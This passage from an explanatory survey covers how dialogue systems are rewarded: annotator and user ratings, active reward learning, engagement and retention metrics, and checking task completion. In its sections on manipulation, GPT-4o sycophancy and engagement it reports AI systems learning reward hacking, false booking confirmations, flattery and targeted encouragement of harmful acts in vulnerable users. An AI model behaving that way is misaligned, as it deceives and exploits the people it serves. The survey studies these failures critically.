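| After learning that they disagreed | 0.18 | 31% |
| After seeing each other's ratings | 0.40 | 36% |
| After a discussion | 0.96 | 35% |

After discussion, the annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other, but their labels matched users' ratings hardly any better. Merging the top two grades raises the match with users to about 62%, and discussion hardly changes that figure either. High agreement between annotators may mean only that they have adopted the same view, though researchers often report it as evidence that their labels are good.

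The researchers also examined 33 conversations in which the user's rating and the annotators' differed by at least two grades. In 29 of them, the user gave the lower rating. Users most often complained that replies were too short to be useful, but also that they were too long, slow or aggressive in tone. A system trained on the annotators' labels would have received high rewards for these conversations.

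Labels are also expensive. The study's 1,131 conversations cost about $8,000, including labels for what the user and the assistant were doing in each turn. At that price, 100,000 labelled conversations would cost about $700,000. Collecting conversations with an automated assistant would be cheaper, since Chu and colleagues had to pay people to play the assistant.

### Guidelines that decide the answer

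Agreement depends heavily on what the guidelines ask annotators to do. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared two sets of guidelines on conversations with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Under the interaction quality scheme, annotators rate the whole conversation up to the current turn. Under the researchers' own scheme, response quality, they rate only the latest response, from 1 (fails to understand the user's goal) to 5 (satisfies the goal completely), and may also look at what the user says next.

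Eight users pursued 30 assigned goals. For half of the goals they rated each response, and for the other half they rated the interaction so far, so each set of guidelines had matching user ratings.

| Guidelines | Correlation between annotators | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction quality | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Response quality | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Interaction quality was hard to rate partly because annotators had to decide what counted as one interaction. The guidelines required them to start afresh when the user turned to an unrelated goal, but they hardly agreed on where new goals began (kappa = 0.16), according to *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019). This problem rarely arises on a bus information line, because every caller wants bus information.

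The response quality labels are more reliable partly because they measure something narrower. Each level of the scale describes how far the response meets the user's goal, so the scale comes close to measuring task completion turn by turn. If a system asks for the part of town three times, an annotator who rates each response separately may not lower the score for the caller's growing annoyance. Most of the Alexa domains in the test also involved single commands, which are easier to judge than a long conversation to make a booking.

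Labels also depend on other details of the guidelines, so a system trained on them partly reflects the choices of whoever wrote the guidelines. The 40 annotators in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) had to rate the user's satisfaction before seeing the user's next message, whereas Bodigutla and colleagues told their annotators to use that message. If a reply seems fine but the user then objects, the two sets of guidelines could produce opposite labels. *Context Does Matter* (2024) found that annotators' labels also change with how much of the conversation they see, and that they agree more about how useful a reply is when they see a shorter, more focused extract.

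### Personal rating scales

Even accurate raters use scales differently. One user gives a 5 to any reply without an obvious fault, while another gives a 4 to the best reply she has ever had. This difference only adds noise if strict and lenient users make similar requests. But if strict users make more requests of one kind, the system learns from their low ratings that it handles those requests badly, even when it doesn't.

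The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, from May 2026, measures how much knowing a user's rating habits helps to predict their ratings. In the study, 115 people discussed recipes, gifts, travel and learning plans with AI assistants, and rated 8,060 replies from 1 to 5. The researchers had a language model predict these ratings with and without a summary of the same user's ratings on other kinds of task. The summary describes what separates a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for that user.

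The best judge without personal information had a correlation of 0.21 with users' ratings, and the judge with the summary and an adjusted scale had 0.36. A program that copied the user's rating of a similar earlier reply reached 0.33, so much of the gain may come from knowing how generously the user rates. Even the best correlation is low. The participants were mostly students using Chinese.

The simplest adjustment in the study shifts the predicted scores so that their average matches the user's past average:

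adjusted score = predicted score + user's past average − average predicted score

If a judge gives an average of 4.4 to replies for a user whose past average is 3.4, the adjustment subtracts one point from every score. This makes scores from different users comparable, but it would hide progress. If the system improved and every reply scored a point higher, the judge's average would also rise by a point, and the adjustment would cancel the improvement. To compare assistants, the benchmark therefore converts scores using a fixed set of reference ratings for each user.

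### Users who decline to rate

Most users don't rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. The assistant showed thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to every reply, but the 372 developers in the sample rated something in only about 120 of their roughly 6,300 conversations (2%), and rated 0.6% of individual turns. Nam and colleagues explain that developers have little reason to interrupt their work to give feedback. Customers of the fundraising platform in Potteiger's study rated more often, but still rated fewer than 6% of their conversations.

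At a response rate of 2%, a designer needs 50,000 conversations to collect 1,000 ratings. The ratings also contain little detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes that most such feedback amounts to accepting or rejecting a reply and argues that designers should make it easier for users to explain what went wrong.

Non-response also distorts the results if satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The designer receives 80 positive and 120 negative ratings, so the system appears to satisfy 40% of its users when it really satisfies 80%.

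A constant distortion of this kind would still leave most policies in the correct order. It does more damage when the system can influence who responds. Su and colleagues note that callers often hang up as soon as they have what they need, while others hang up in frustration. If training ignores calls without a rating, a system can avoid low ratings by annoying dissatisfied callers until they hang up before the rating question. Counting a missing rating as a failure removes this incentive, but it also penalises the system when callers get what they need quickly and hang up without rating the call.

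### Keeping only ratings that pass a check

Researchers who know the goal can discard every call in which the user's report disagrees with the objective measure. Gašić and colleagues first tried this on 1,952 calls from their live experiment, of which 1,362 had a user report that matched the objective measure. They trained one policy on all the calls and another on only the matching ones, then tested both with a simulated user. The policy trained on fewer but more accurate ratings performed clearly better.

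In a 2013 follow-up, *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues applied the same filter during live training on a more complex restaurant system. Of the first 1,274 calls, 1,081 passed. Learning was smooth this time, without the earlier cycle. After about 1,000 calls, the policy achieved a success rate of 96.8% with new callers, compared with 93.5% for a policy trained on 10,000 simulated dialogues and 91.2% for one trained on 100,000. The researchers had also improved the learning method, which may partly explain the smoother training.

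The filter restores the full gap of 20 points between success and failure, but it removes a larger share of failed calls than of successful ones. With the probabilities for the policy trained on a simulator, it keeps 94% of complete tasks but only 32% of incomplete ones, because callers report the other 68% as successes. An action that leads to a complete task half the time would then appear to succeed in 75% of the remaining calls. The system also receives no penalty when a caller mistakes a failure for a success, because the filter removes those calls before training.

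The main limitation is that the filter requires a known goal, so it suits experiments with hired callers but not most deployed systems.

### More raters, or comparisons instead of scores

A designer can have several annotators label each conversation and use the majority label. If each of three annotators is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. But annotators often miss the same things. In Chu and colleagues' study, when two annotators gave one grade and the third gave another, the user agreed with the majority in 48% of conversations and with the third annotator in 37%, so the majority was only a slightly better guide to the user's opinion. This method also cannot reduce errors in the user's own rating, because each conversation has only one user.

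Another remedy is to ask raters which of two conversations was better. This avoids the problem of personal scales, since a strict rater and a generous one can agree on the order. Chu and colleagues tried a version of this, using the scores only to rank two conversations by the same user. The annotators' order matched the user's in 71% to 77% of pairs, depending on how the researchers combined the three annotators' opinions. Guessing would be right about half the time, so annotators have some idea of what users prefer. Discussion did not improve this result either.

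Comparisons are hard to collect from users, because a customer who has booked a table will not book it again with another version of the system. Comparisons also do not correct for preferences that all raters share, such as a liking for flattery.

### Asking only when the model is uncertain

*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that doesn't require known goals or a rating for every call. A reward model learns to predict whether the caller will report success, and the system asks the caller only when the prediction is uncertain. Choosing which examples to label in this way is called active learning. The reward model and the dialogue policy learn at the same time from the same calls.

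Before training, the researchers built a neural network that condenses a call of any length into a list of 64 numbers. It learned to do this from 8,565 earlier calls by trying to reconstruct each call from its list, so it needed no labels. After each new call, the method works as follows:

1. The network converts the call into its list of numbers, d.
2. A Gaussian process compares d with the lists for calls that users have already rated. The similarity between two calls is largest when their lists are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows.
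3. From these comparisons it calculates an estimate μ, which is positive if similar calls mostly succeeded, and a variance σ², which is large if it has few similar calls to go on. The probability of success is p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. If p lies between 1 − λ and λ, the system asks the caller whether she found all the information she was looking for. Her answer determines the reward, and the call joins the set of rated examples.
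5. If p lies outside that range, the system doesn't ask and uses the prediction as if it were her answer.
6. The policy learns from the usual reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn.

At first λ is 1, so the system asks every user for a rating. Over the first 50 calls λ falls to 0.85, and from then on the system asks only if the probability of success, p, is between 15% and 85%. For example, suppose μ is 1.5. If σ² is 0.2, p is 91% and the system doesn't ask. If σ² is 3 because the call is unlike earlier ones, p is 77% and the system asks.

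The Gaussian process also includes a noise term, which allows for some wrong answers. One careless rating therefore has little effect on later predictions when there are many similar calls.

Su and colleagues trained three policies per method on paid callers looking for restaurants in Cambridge. The table gives the share of callers who reported success, with standard errors.

| Source of the reward | Calls 400 to 500 | Calls 500 to 850 |
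|---|---|---|
| Reports that match the known goal | 85.0% ± 2.1 | not tested |
| Success predictor trained on simulated calls | 89.0% ± 1.8 | not tested |
| Every caller's report | 90.7% ± 1.7 | 87.1% ± 1.0 |
| Active learning | 91.7% ± 1.6 | 90.9% ± 0.9 |

Active learning used about 150 reports per policy, while the system that learned from every report used 850. The two performed about equally well up to call 500, and after that active learning was significantly better. The researchers attribute this to active learning's tolerance of wrong answers. The filter based on known goals did worst and needed about 700 calls to collect 500 usable ones. However, the comparison may be unfair to the filter, because the test counts callers' reports, which the other live systems were learning to predict or increase.

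The reward model was less accurate on failures than on successes. Across the three policies, the system relied on the model's prediction in 2,096 calls. Callers reported failure in 204 of these, but the model classified only 52% of those failures correctly, so the policy received 20 points for each of the other 98 or so. The model had few failures to learn from because the policy already succeeded in most calls.

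These mistakes may also be hard to correct. Once the model predicts with high confidence that a certain kind of call will succeed, the system stops asking callers about it. If the policy later starts to fail in calls that resemble these, the model will continue to reward it, and the system won't collect the feedback needed to correct the error. A designer could reduce this risk by also asking callers about a small random sample of calls, whatever the model predicts.

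The noise term does not correct errors that most callers share, either, because it treats wrong answers as random exceptions to what similar callers say. If 68% of callers with an incomplete task report success, as in the 2011 experiment, the model will learn that such calls usually succeed.

The callers in this experiment were also paid to answer. If real customers responded as rarely as the developers at Google, 150 requests would get three answers. The response rate would probably be higher, because a direct question at the end of a call is harder to ignore than a thumbs-up button. Even so, the system would have to ask many more than 150 customers.

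## Rewards for chit-chat, where there is no task

Chit-chat has no task outcome to reward, so a designer has to build the whole reward from other evidence: how long people talk, what they write, how they rate the conversation and whether they come back. In a booking call, by contrast, the reward starts from whether the caller got the right table, and turn penalties and satisfaction scores only adjust it.

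All of this evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the man who had an awful day at work returns to the chat program the next evening and talks with it for twenty turns before saying good night. He spends six turns correcting the program, which has confused his manager with the colleague who spoke up for him. In the others he goes over the presentation again and wonders whether to resign. The table shows how this conversation scores under four assumptions about why people keep talking.

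| Designer's assumption | Rule | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| People stay because they enjoy the conversation | +1 per turn | +20 |
| People stay because they haven't got what they need | −1 per turn | −20 |
| Corrections show confusion, other turns show enjoyment | −1 per correction, +1 per other turn | +8 |
| Six turns are company, and more suggest dependence | +1 for each of the first six turns, −1 for each later one | −8 |

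On the booking line, a turn penalty that is slightly too large makes the system ask slightly too few questions, because the 20 points for success still outweigh the penalty. But if length is the only term in a chit-chat reward, its sign determines the whole policy. The best policy is to keep the man talking indefinitely at +1 per turn, and to say good night immediately at −1.

### Hand-written measures of a good reply

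One alternative is to score the replies themselves. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, worked with neural networks that had learned to converse from film and television subtitles. These networks often replied "I don't know", which is common in subtitles and fits almost any message but tends to end the conversation. The researchers wrote a reward with three terms:

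- Ease of answering: r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/|s|) log p(s | a). Here a is the system's reply, s runs over eight dull answers such as "I have no idea", |s| is the length of the dull answer, and p(s | a) is the probability that an ordinary network would respond to a with s. The term is high if the reply is unlikely to draw a dull answer.
- New information: r₂ = −log cos(h, h′), where h and h′ are lists of numbers that represent the system's previous turn and its new one. The cosine is close to 1 if the two turns have similar meanings, and r₂ is then close to 0.
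- Coherence: r₃ = (1/|a|) log p(a | context) + (1/|q|) log p(q | a), where q is the message that the system is answering. The term is high if the reply is likely given the conversation so far and the message is likely given the reply.

The total reward is 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃. Two copies of the system talked to each other for up to five turns at a time and learned from the result.

To test the system, Li and colleagues started 1,000 simulated conversations and counted the turns until one copy gave a dull reply or repeated itself. A network trained only to imitate subtitles lasted 2.68 turns on average, a version trained on coherence alone lasted 3.40, and the version trained on the full reward lasted 4.48. The full reward also penalises dullness and repetition, so this test partly repeats it, and human judgments are more independent evidence. Judges preferred the full-reward version to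 the coherence-only version in 72% of 200 simulated conversations and the reverse in 12%. For single replies, the figures were 40% and 36%. However, the judges read conversations between two programs, so the result doesn't show that people would enjoy talking to either version.

These formulas can reward bad conversation. r₂ is 0.11 when consecutive turns have a cosine of 0.9, and 2.3 when the cosine is 0.1. It grows without limit as the cosine approaches 0, so it rewards abrupt changes of subject, and only the coherence term counteracts this. Li and colleagues found that the system sometimes started a less relevant topic. It also tended to end its turn with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?" In one simulation the two copies kept asking each other's name and age. The repetition penalty didn't prevent this because it compares a turn only with the same speaker's previous one, so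 a speaker can avoid it by alternating between two questions.

Li and colleagues saw it as a fundamental problem that no hand-written formula can cover everything that makes a conversation good. They thought rewards should ideally come from people.

### Turns per session and user ratings

Companies whose chat systems already had users could measure people's behaviour directly. Microsoft judged XiaoIce, its social chatbot in China, by the average number of turns per session. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams, people who chatted with a team's system through an Alexa device rated the conversation from 1 to 5.

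Turns per session is an ambiguous reward, since a twenty-turn conversation can be good or bad. A system can raise the number of turns by misunderstanding people, so that they have to explain themselves again, or by hinting at an interesting story and taking ten turns to tell it. Ratings are noisy, and a system could raise them by steering everyone towards a few rehearsed subjects and agreeing with whatever they say.

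Long sessions may not mean more use overall. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined logs from Zo, another Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. These correlations don't show that long conversations put people off, since some users may try a chatbot once, at length, out of curiosity. But a system that learned to prolong each session would not necessarily bring people back.

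### Learning from people's reactions

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, combined conversation length with several other signs of enjoyment. They put more than 40 chat models online, collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and model replies, and trained new models on this fixed collection. This meant that no partly trained model had to learn by talking to people, and the researchers could devise new rewards later and calculate them from the same logs.

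Their reward is a weighted sum of seven signals. The last column gives one way a system could earn each signal while conversing badly.

| Signal | Weight | How to score well and converse badly |
|---|---|---|
| The system asks a question | 0.157 | end every reply with "why?" |
| The user laughs (types "ha") | 0.153 | talk nonsense |
| Number of words the user writes | 0.148 | misunderstand him, so that he explains again |
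| Positive sentiment from the user | 0.142 | flatter him and avoid unwelcome subjects |
| Sentiment improves during the conversation | 0.142 | annoy him first, then apologise |
| The reply resembles the user's message | 0.138 | repeat what he has just written |
| Length of the conversation | 0.120 | discourage him from leaving |

The researchers had to divide the reward for conversation length among many replies. In a conversation of N turns, the reply at turn n receives γᴺ⁻ⁿ × N. With γ at 0.5, the value they used in training, the nineteenth reply of a twenty-turn conversation receives 10 points, the fifteenth 0.6 and the tenth 0.02. Almost all the credit for a long conversation therefore goes to the last few replies before the user left.

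A model trained only to maximise the total reward asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" To prevent this, Jaques and colleagues subtracted a penalty for diverging from the original language model's probabilities. Such a penalty is now a standard precaution in training language models. On a scale from 1 to 7, paid participants rated the quality of the model without the penalty at 1.87 on average, and the best version with it at 2.60.

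The penalty kept the language intelligible, and the models trained with it became more polite and cheerful. They drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the original model did, but their quality ratings were no higher. Jaques and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in quality to rewards that don't fully cover what makes a conversation good.

They also trained a separate model on each signal. The one trained on positive sentiment had the highest total over five rating scales (15.4 out of 35), followed by the one trained to ask questions (14.7). Length scored 13.6, laughter 13.0 and similarity 12.4. Users' own upvotes and downvotes scored only 13.0, probably because people rarely voted. Each total has a margin of about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the order is uncertain. Positive sentiment is probably a better signal than similarity, but the difference between it and asking questions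 is too small to show that it is better.

### Training for engagement and measuring retention

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained reward models on 50 million partial conversations from the app. They assumed that people stop talking because the last few replies bored them, so they labelled the last K replies in each conversation 0 and all earlier replies 1. With K at 2, which worked best, the first 18 replies in a 20-turn conversation count as engaging and the last two do not. Jaques and colleagues' formula does nearly the opposite, giving the most credit to the replies at the end.

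The reward model learned to predict this label for any reply. For each user message, the app generated four candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. Choosing among replies leaves the chat model unchanged, so it offers less opportunity to exploit the label than reinforcement learning would. Irvine and colleagues describe this method as a first step towards reinforcement learning.

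A second label counted a reply as good unless the user pressed a button to request a different one. A third label also required the conversation to continue. Each reward model served a separate group of new users for thirty days. Retention is the share of users who were chatting on the thirtieth day after their first conversation, and all changes are relative to a group without a reward model.

| Label for a good reply | Conversation length | Retention |
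|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| User doesn't request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

The label that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, possibly because a reply can draw one more message by leaving something unresolved or provoking a correction, and neither gives people a reason to return the next day. Requesting another reply is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction than sending another message. If the margins are standard errors, the gap of 12.6 points between the first two labels is about twice its own standard error, just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap between the last two labels could easily be due to chance.

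The experiment is good evidence that conversation length and retention are different targets, but it provides no evidence that the retained users were better off. A character could retain a lonely user by telling him it misses him when he is away, or by breaking off a story every night just before the end. He would count towards retention the same as a user who returns because the conversations cheer her up.

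### Manipulation learned from simulated feedback

A designer can train directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that most chat services let users give, instead of inferring approval from behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. In each round, the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad feedback and trained the model to produce more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones.

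| Setting | What the simulated users approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | support for the plan | to encourage it |
| A user wants a booking, but the booking software fails | no mention of an error | to claim that it made the booking, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | advice that led to the harmful act, which they then enjoyed | to leave out the risks |
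| A user asks a political question | agreement | to agree with even extreme views |

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the model falsely told users that it had booked their tickets, because they could not see the error and gave good feedback to a confident confirmation. The restaurant line was also a false booking announcement, but its mistaken reward came from a program that searches for keywords rather than from the user.

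Williams and colleagues accept that few real people in a therapy-like conversation would reward a model for encouraging them to harm themselves, so they repeated the experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This makes sense because the model can adapt its reply to each user. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, while the other users do the reverse. If the model treated everyone alike, encouragement would average −0.96 and honesty +0.96, so it would always be honest. But if a user's messages indicate a probability q that he is susceptible, encouragement earns 2q − 1 on average and honesty earns 1 − 2q, so encouragement earns more when q is above 50%. q reaches 50% when the messages contain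 signs that are 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others.

Such signs were easy to find in the simulation because the researchers had another model write each user's background, with instructions to hint that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people are harder to tell apart from a few messages, so although the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, it doesn't show how often that would happen. A service that stores months of conversations would have far more evidence about each user.

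The model's behaviour was also hard to detect and correct. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were often no worse than before. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round improved its results on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using an LLM judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some settings the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

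### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a much milder version of the problem reached the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

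According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

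Harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while newer signals give the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 1.

| Weight of the newer signals | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Suppose two changes to the reward each shift a quarter of the weight to signals like these. The candid reply still scores higher than the flattering one after either change alone, but after both the flattering reply scores higher, and training favours it.

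OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much that signal contributed. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

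Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The results were good, which is to be expected if users' approval was part of both the reward and the test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision.

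### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

Approval would be a safer reward if people gave the most approval to the conversations that served them best. Hall and Hart (2026) tested this in *Does AI encourage lax thinking…?* (*Computers in Human Behavior*). They asked 438 participants to choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the participant's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model without special instructions.

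*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the study, reports that participants liked the agreeing chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the agreeing one.

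Common engagement measures would therefore favour different chatbots in this experiment. A reward based on ratings or people's willingness to return would favour the agreeing chatbot, while Jaques and colleagues' count of the words users write would favour the challenging one. A designer who picked one of these measures for convenience would also affect how much the system disagrees with people.

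The study measured how much participants thought they had learned, not what they knew afterwards or whether they handled the relationship better. As Lee points out, it also covered only one conversation on one kind of subject. People might come to trust a challenging chatbot more over several months, or stop using it.

Other experiments suggest that a model's agreement can affect what people do. Cheng (2026) reports in *Science* that AI models affirmed the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than human respondents did. When participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, an agreeing model made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but more willing to use the model again. In a preprint of the study, Cheng (2025) adds that the 1,604 participants in the two experiments rated the agreeing replies as better and trusted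 the agreeing model more. Willingness to repair the relationship is only an intention stated straight after a conversation, but it is closer to a real outcome than self-reported learning, and the agreeing model lowered it while receiving higher approval.

Making a model less agreeable seems fairly easy. Lee describes an experiment in which De la Rosa and Madisetti ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusions. Replies that affirmed the delusion fell by 73.8% when they told the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user. The harder problem is commercial, because Hall and Hart's participants were less keen to return to the chatbot that disagreed with them.

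### What developers say they optimise

In its 2025 account, OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT on many reward signals at once. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI says the relative weights of the signals affect how the trained model behaves. It doesn't publish those weights, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy the company would give up for a given increase in user approval.

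After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users rate the model well. User approval is therefore one of several considerations in deciding whether to release a model, though it can still be part of the reward.

Irvine and colleagues, at Chai, describe retention as the overall measure that companies often want to maximise. They argue that the goal of a chit-chat system is to entertain people, and that entertained users are likely to talk for longer and return. Engagement is therefore close to being the product for a company like Chai, whereas OpenAI has to weigh it against the accuracy of its advice.

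### The case for enjoyment and retention

Designers should still care whether people enjoy a conversation. Nobody demands proof that a novel or a card game improved someone, and an adult is entitled to spend an evening talking to a fictional pirate. A system that treated every long chat as a symptom of dependence would be patronising and dull. Lee makes a related point about comfort, that a chatbot may be accurate but cruel if it begins by contradicting someone who has had a terrible day. The man from the start of this section might have benefited from being challenged about resigning, but hardly from being challenged about whether his manager had really humiliated him.

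Retention also contains information that ratings lack. On the Chai app, 84.3% of rated replies received the maximum four stars, so the ratings barely distinguish good replies from adequate ones. When Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on these ratings, conversations became at most 9.8% longer, and a model that predicted only four-star ratings had almost no effect (+1.2% ± 2.5). Retention can be measured for every user, whereas only a minority leave ratings. Returning also takes more effort than pressing a star, and people rarely do it out of politeness. It reflects some delayed consequences too, since users who discover that a chatbot misled them may not come back.

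These are strong reasons to measure retention, especially for systems that people use for entertainment, but weaker reasons to train on it. Retention is informative because people freely choose how to spend their time, and a system trained to increase it may learn to influence those choices by means other than better conversation, as in the unfinished bedtime story. Retention also depends on much besides the conversation. Irvine and colleagues found that one second of added delay shortened conversations by 3.0% and two seconds by 6.1%, so a company could improve its engagement figures by using faster computers, without improving its replies.

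A designer can keep much of the useful information while removing the most harmful incentives. The reward could include complaints, such as requests for another reply, but leave out length, so that the system isn't rewarded for prolonging conversations. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and in the Chai data the absence of complaints improved retention more than longer conversations did. A designer could also ask a sample of users a week later whether they were glad to have had the conversation. This would better measure what they approve of on reflection, though few would answer. None of this prevents flattery, which draws few complaints, so the designer still needs a separate test for it.

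### Conversations that mix chat and tasks

Many conversations don't fit either category. Someone booking a table for her daughter's birthday may want to talk about the party, and a turn penalty would train the system to cut her off. A bonus for chatting would train it to postpone the booking. If b is the reward for each turn of chat, the return is

20 × success − task turns + b × chat turns

Suppose a user makes a booking in five task turns and also chats about a party for six turns. The booking alone earns the system a return of 15, and each chat turn adds b. If b is −1, the return falls to 9, so the system would earn more by ignoring the party. If b is +1, the return rises to 21, and the system would earn more by keeping the user talking. If b is 0, the return is 15 whether or not they chat, so the system has no reason to prolong or avoid the subject.

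If the designer also uses a discount factor, chat reduces the return even when b is 0, because it delays the reward for the booking. With γ at 0.95, six turns of chat reduce the final 20 points to 14.7. To avoid this, the designer would have to apply the discount only on task turns.

Someone also has to decide which turns count as chat, and many turns are both chat and part of the task. A system might avoid the penalty by asking "How lovely, how many of you are celebrating?" to learn the party size. The caller probably wouldn't mind that. It would be worse if the system chatted about cakes to distract her from a failed booking, as Williams and colleagues' model might have done. As with satisfaction scores, the remedy is to count her approval only if the table is actually booked.

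The two kinds of conversation are harder to separate when the chat determines whether the task is a good idea. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. If the man with the awful day, after twenty turns about his manager, asks the program to write his resignation letter, a completion reward gives full marks for a letter that meets his request. A turn penalty favours writing it immediately, and he would probably give the letter a thumbs-up. Asking whether he would rather decide in the morning takes an extra turn, may irritate him and leaves the task unfinished for the night, so all three rewards discourage the question.

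## Verifying task completion in deployed systems

Researchers who assign a caller a goal can check afterwards whether the system met it. With real customers, only the customer knows the goal. A company can store every word she writes and every change the conversation makes to its databases, but it has to infer from these records what she wanted and whether she got it. *From research to industry*, an article by a researcher at the French telephone company Orange, notes that a caller who hangs up may have got what he wanted or may have given up.

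The blogger derekchen14 describes a system that books a flight matching every constraint it has collected, but can't receive a reward until someone reads the conversation and marks it as successful. On this view, the limit on reinforcement learning for dialogue is how quickly people can label conversations.

### The available evidence

Most companies can't read every conversation, so they rely on some mixture of the following:

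- **Backend records** show what the system did, such as issuing a refund. They don't show whether the customer wanted that refund, or wanted something else as well.
- **Containment** is the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a human agent. It counts customers who gave up as successes. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe a stricter relative used at the Brazilian bank Nubank, the self-service rate, which is the share of support needs resolved without a human agent. The company then has to decide what "resolved" means.
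- **Absence of repeat contact** means that the customer didn't come back within, say, seven days. She may have gone to a competitor instead. A customer who returns with a new question counts as a failure.
- **The customer's confirmation** is a message such as "thanks, that helped". Polite customers write this anyway, and others are mistaken.
- **Resolution assumed from silence** means that the system gave an answer and the customer wrote nothing more. Customers also fall silent when they lose patience.
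- **Sampled human audits** have staff read some of the transcripts alongside the records. Small samples are imprecise, and auditors miss whatever neither the transcript nor the records contain.

### One thousand refund requests

Suppose an online shop's chat assistant handles 1,000 conversations with customers who all want a refund and are entitled to one. The numbers in this example are invented.

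| What happens | Conversations | Customer's last message | Contact the shop again within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund arrives | 300 | thanks | 10 |
| Correct refund arrives | 200 | none after the answer | 10 |
| Assistant refunds the wrong amount | 40 | thanks | 20 |
| Assistant issues the correct refund, but the bank rejects it days later | 60 | thanks | 40 |
| Assistant explains the rules but issues nothing, and the customer gives up | 150 | none after the answer | 70 |
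| Customer asks for a person, has to give details first, and gives up | 50 | request for a person | 30 |
| Customer asks for a person and reaches one | 200 | request for a person | not counted |

The shop could report any of these success rates for its assistant:

| Measure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Containment | 80% |
| Resolution confirmed by the customer or assumed from silence | 75% |
| No transfer and no repeat contact within seven days | 62% |
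| Refund in the shop's records | 60% |
| Audit of every conversation on the same day | 56% |
| Correct refund arrives | 50% |
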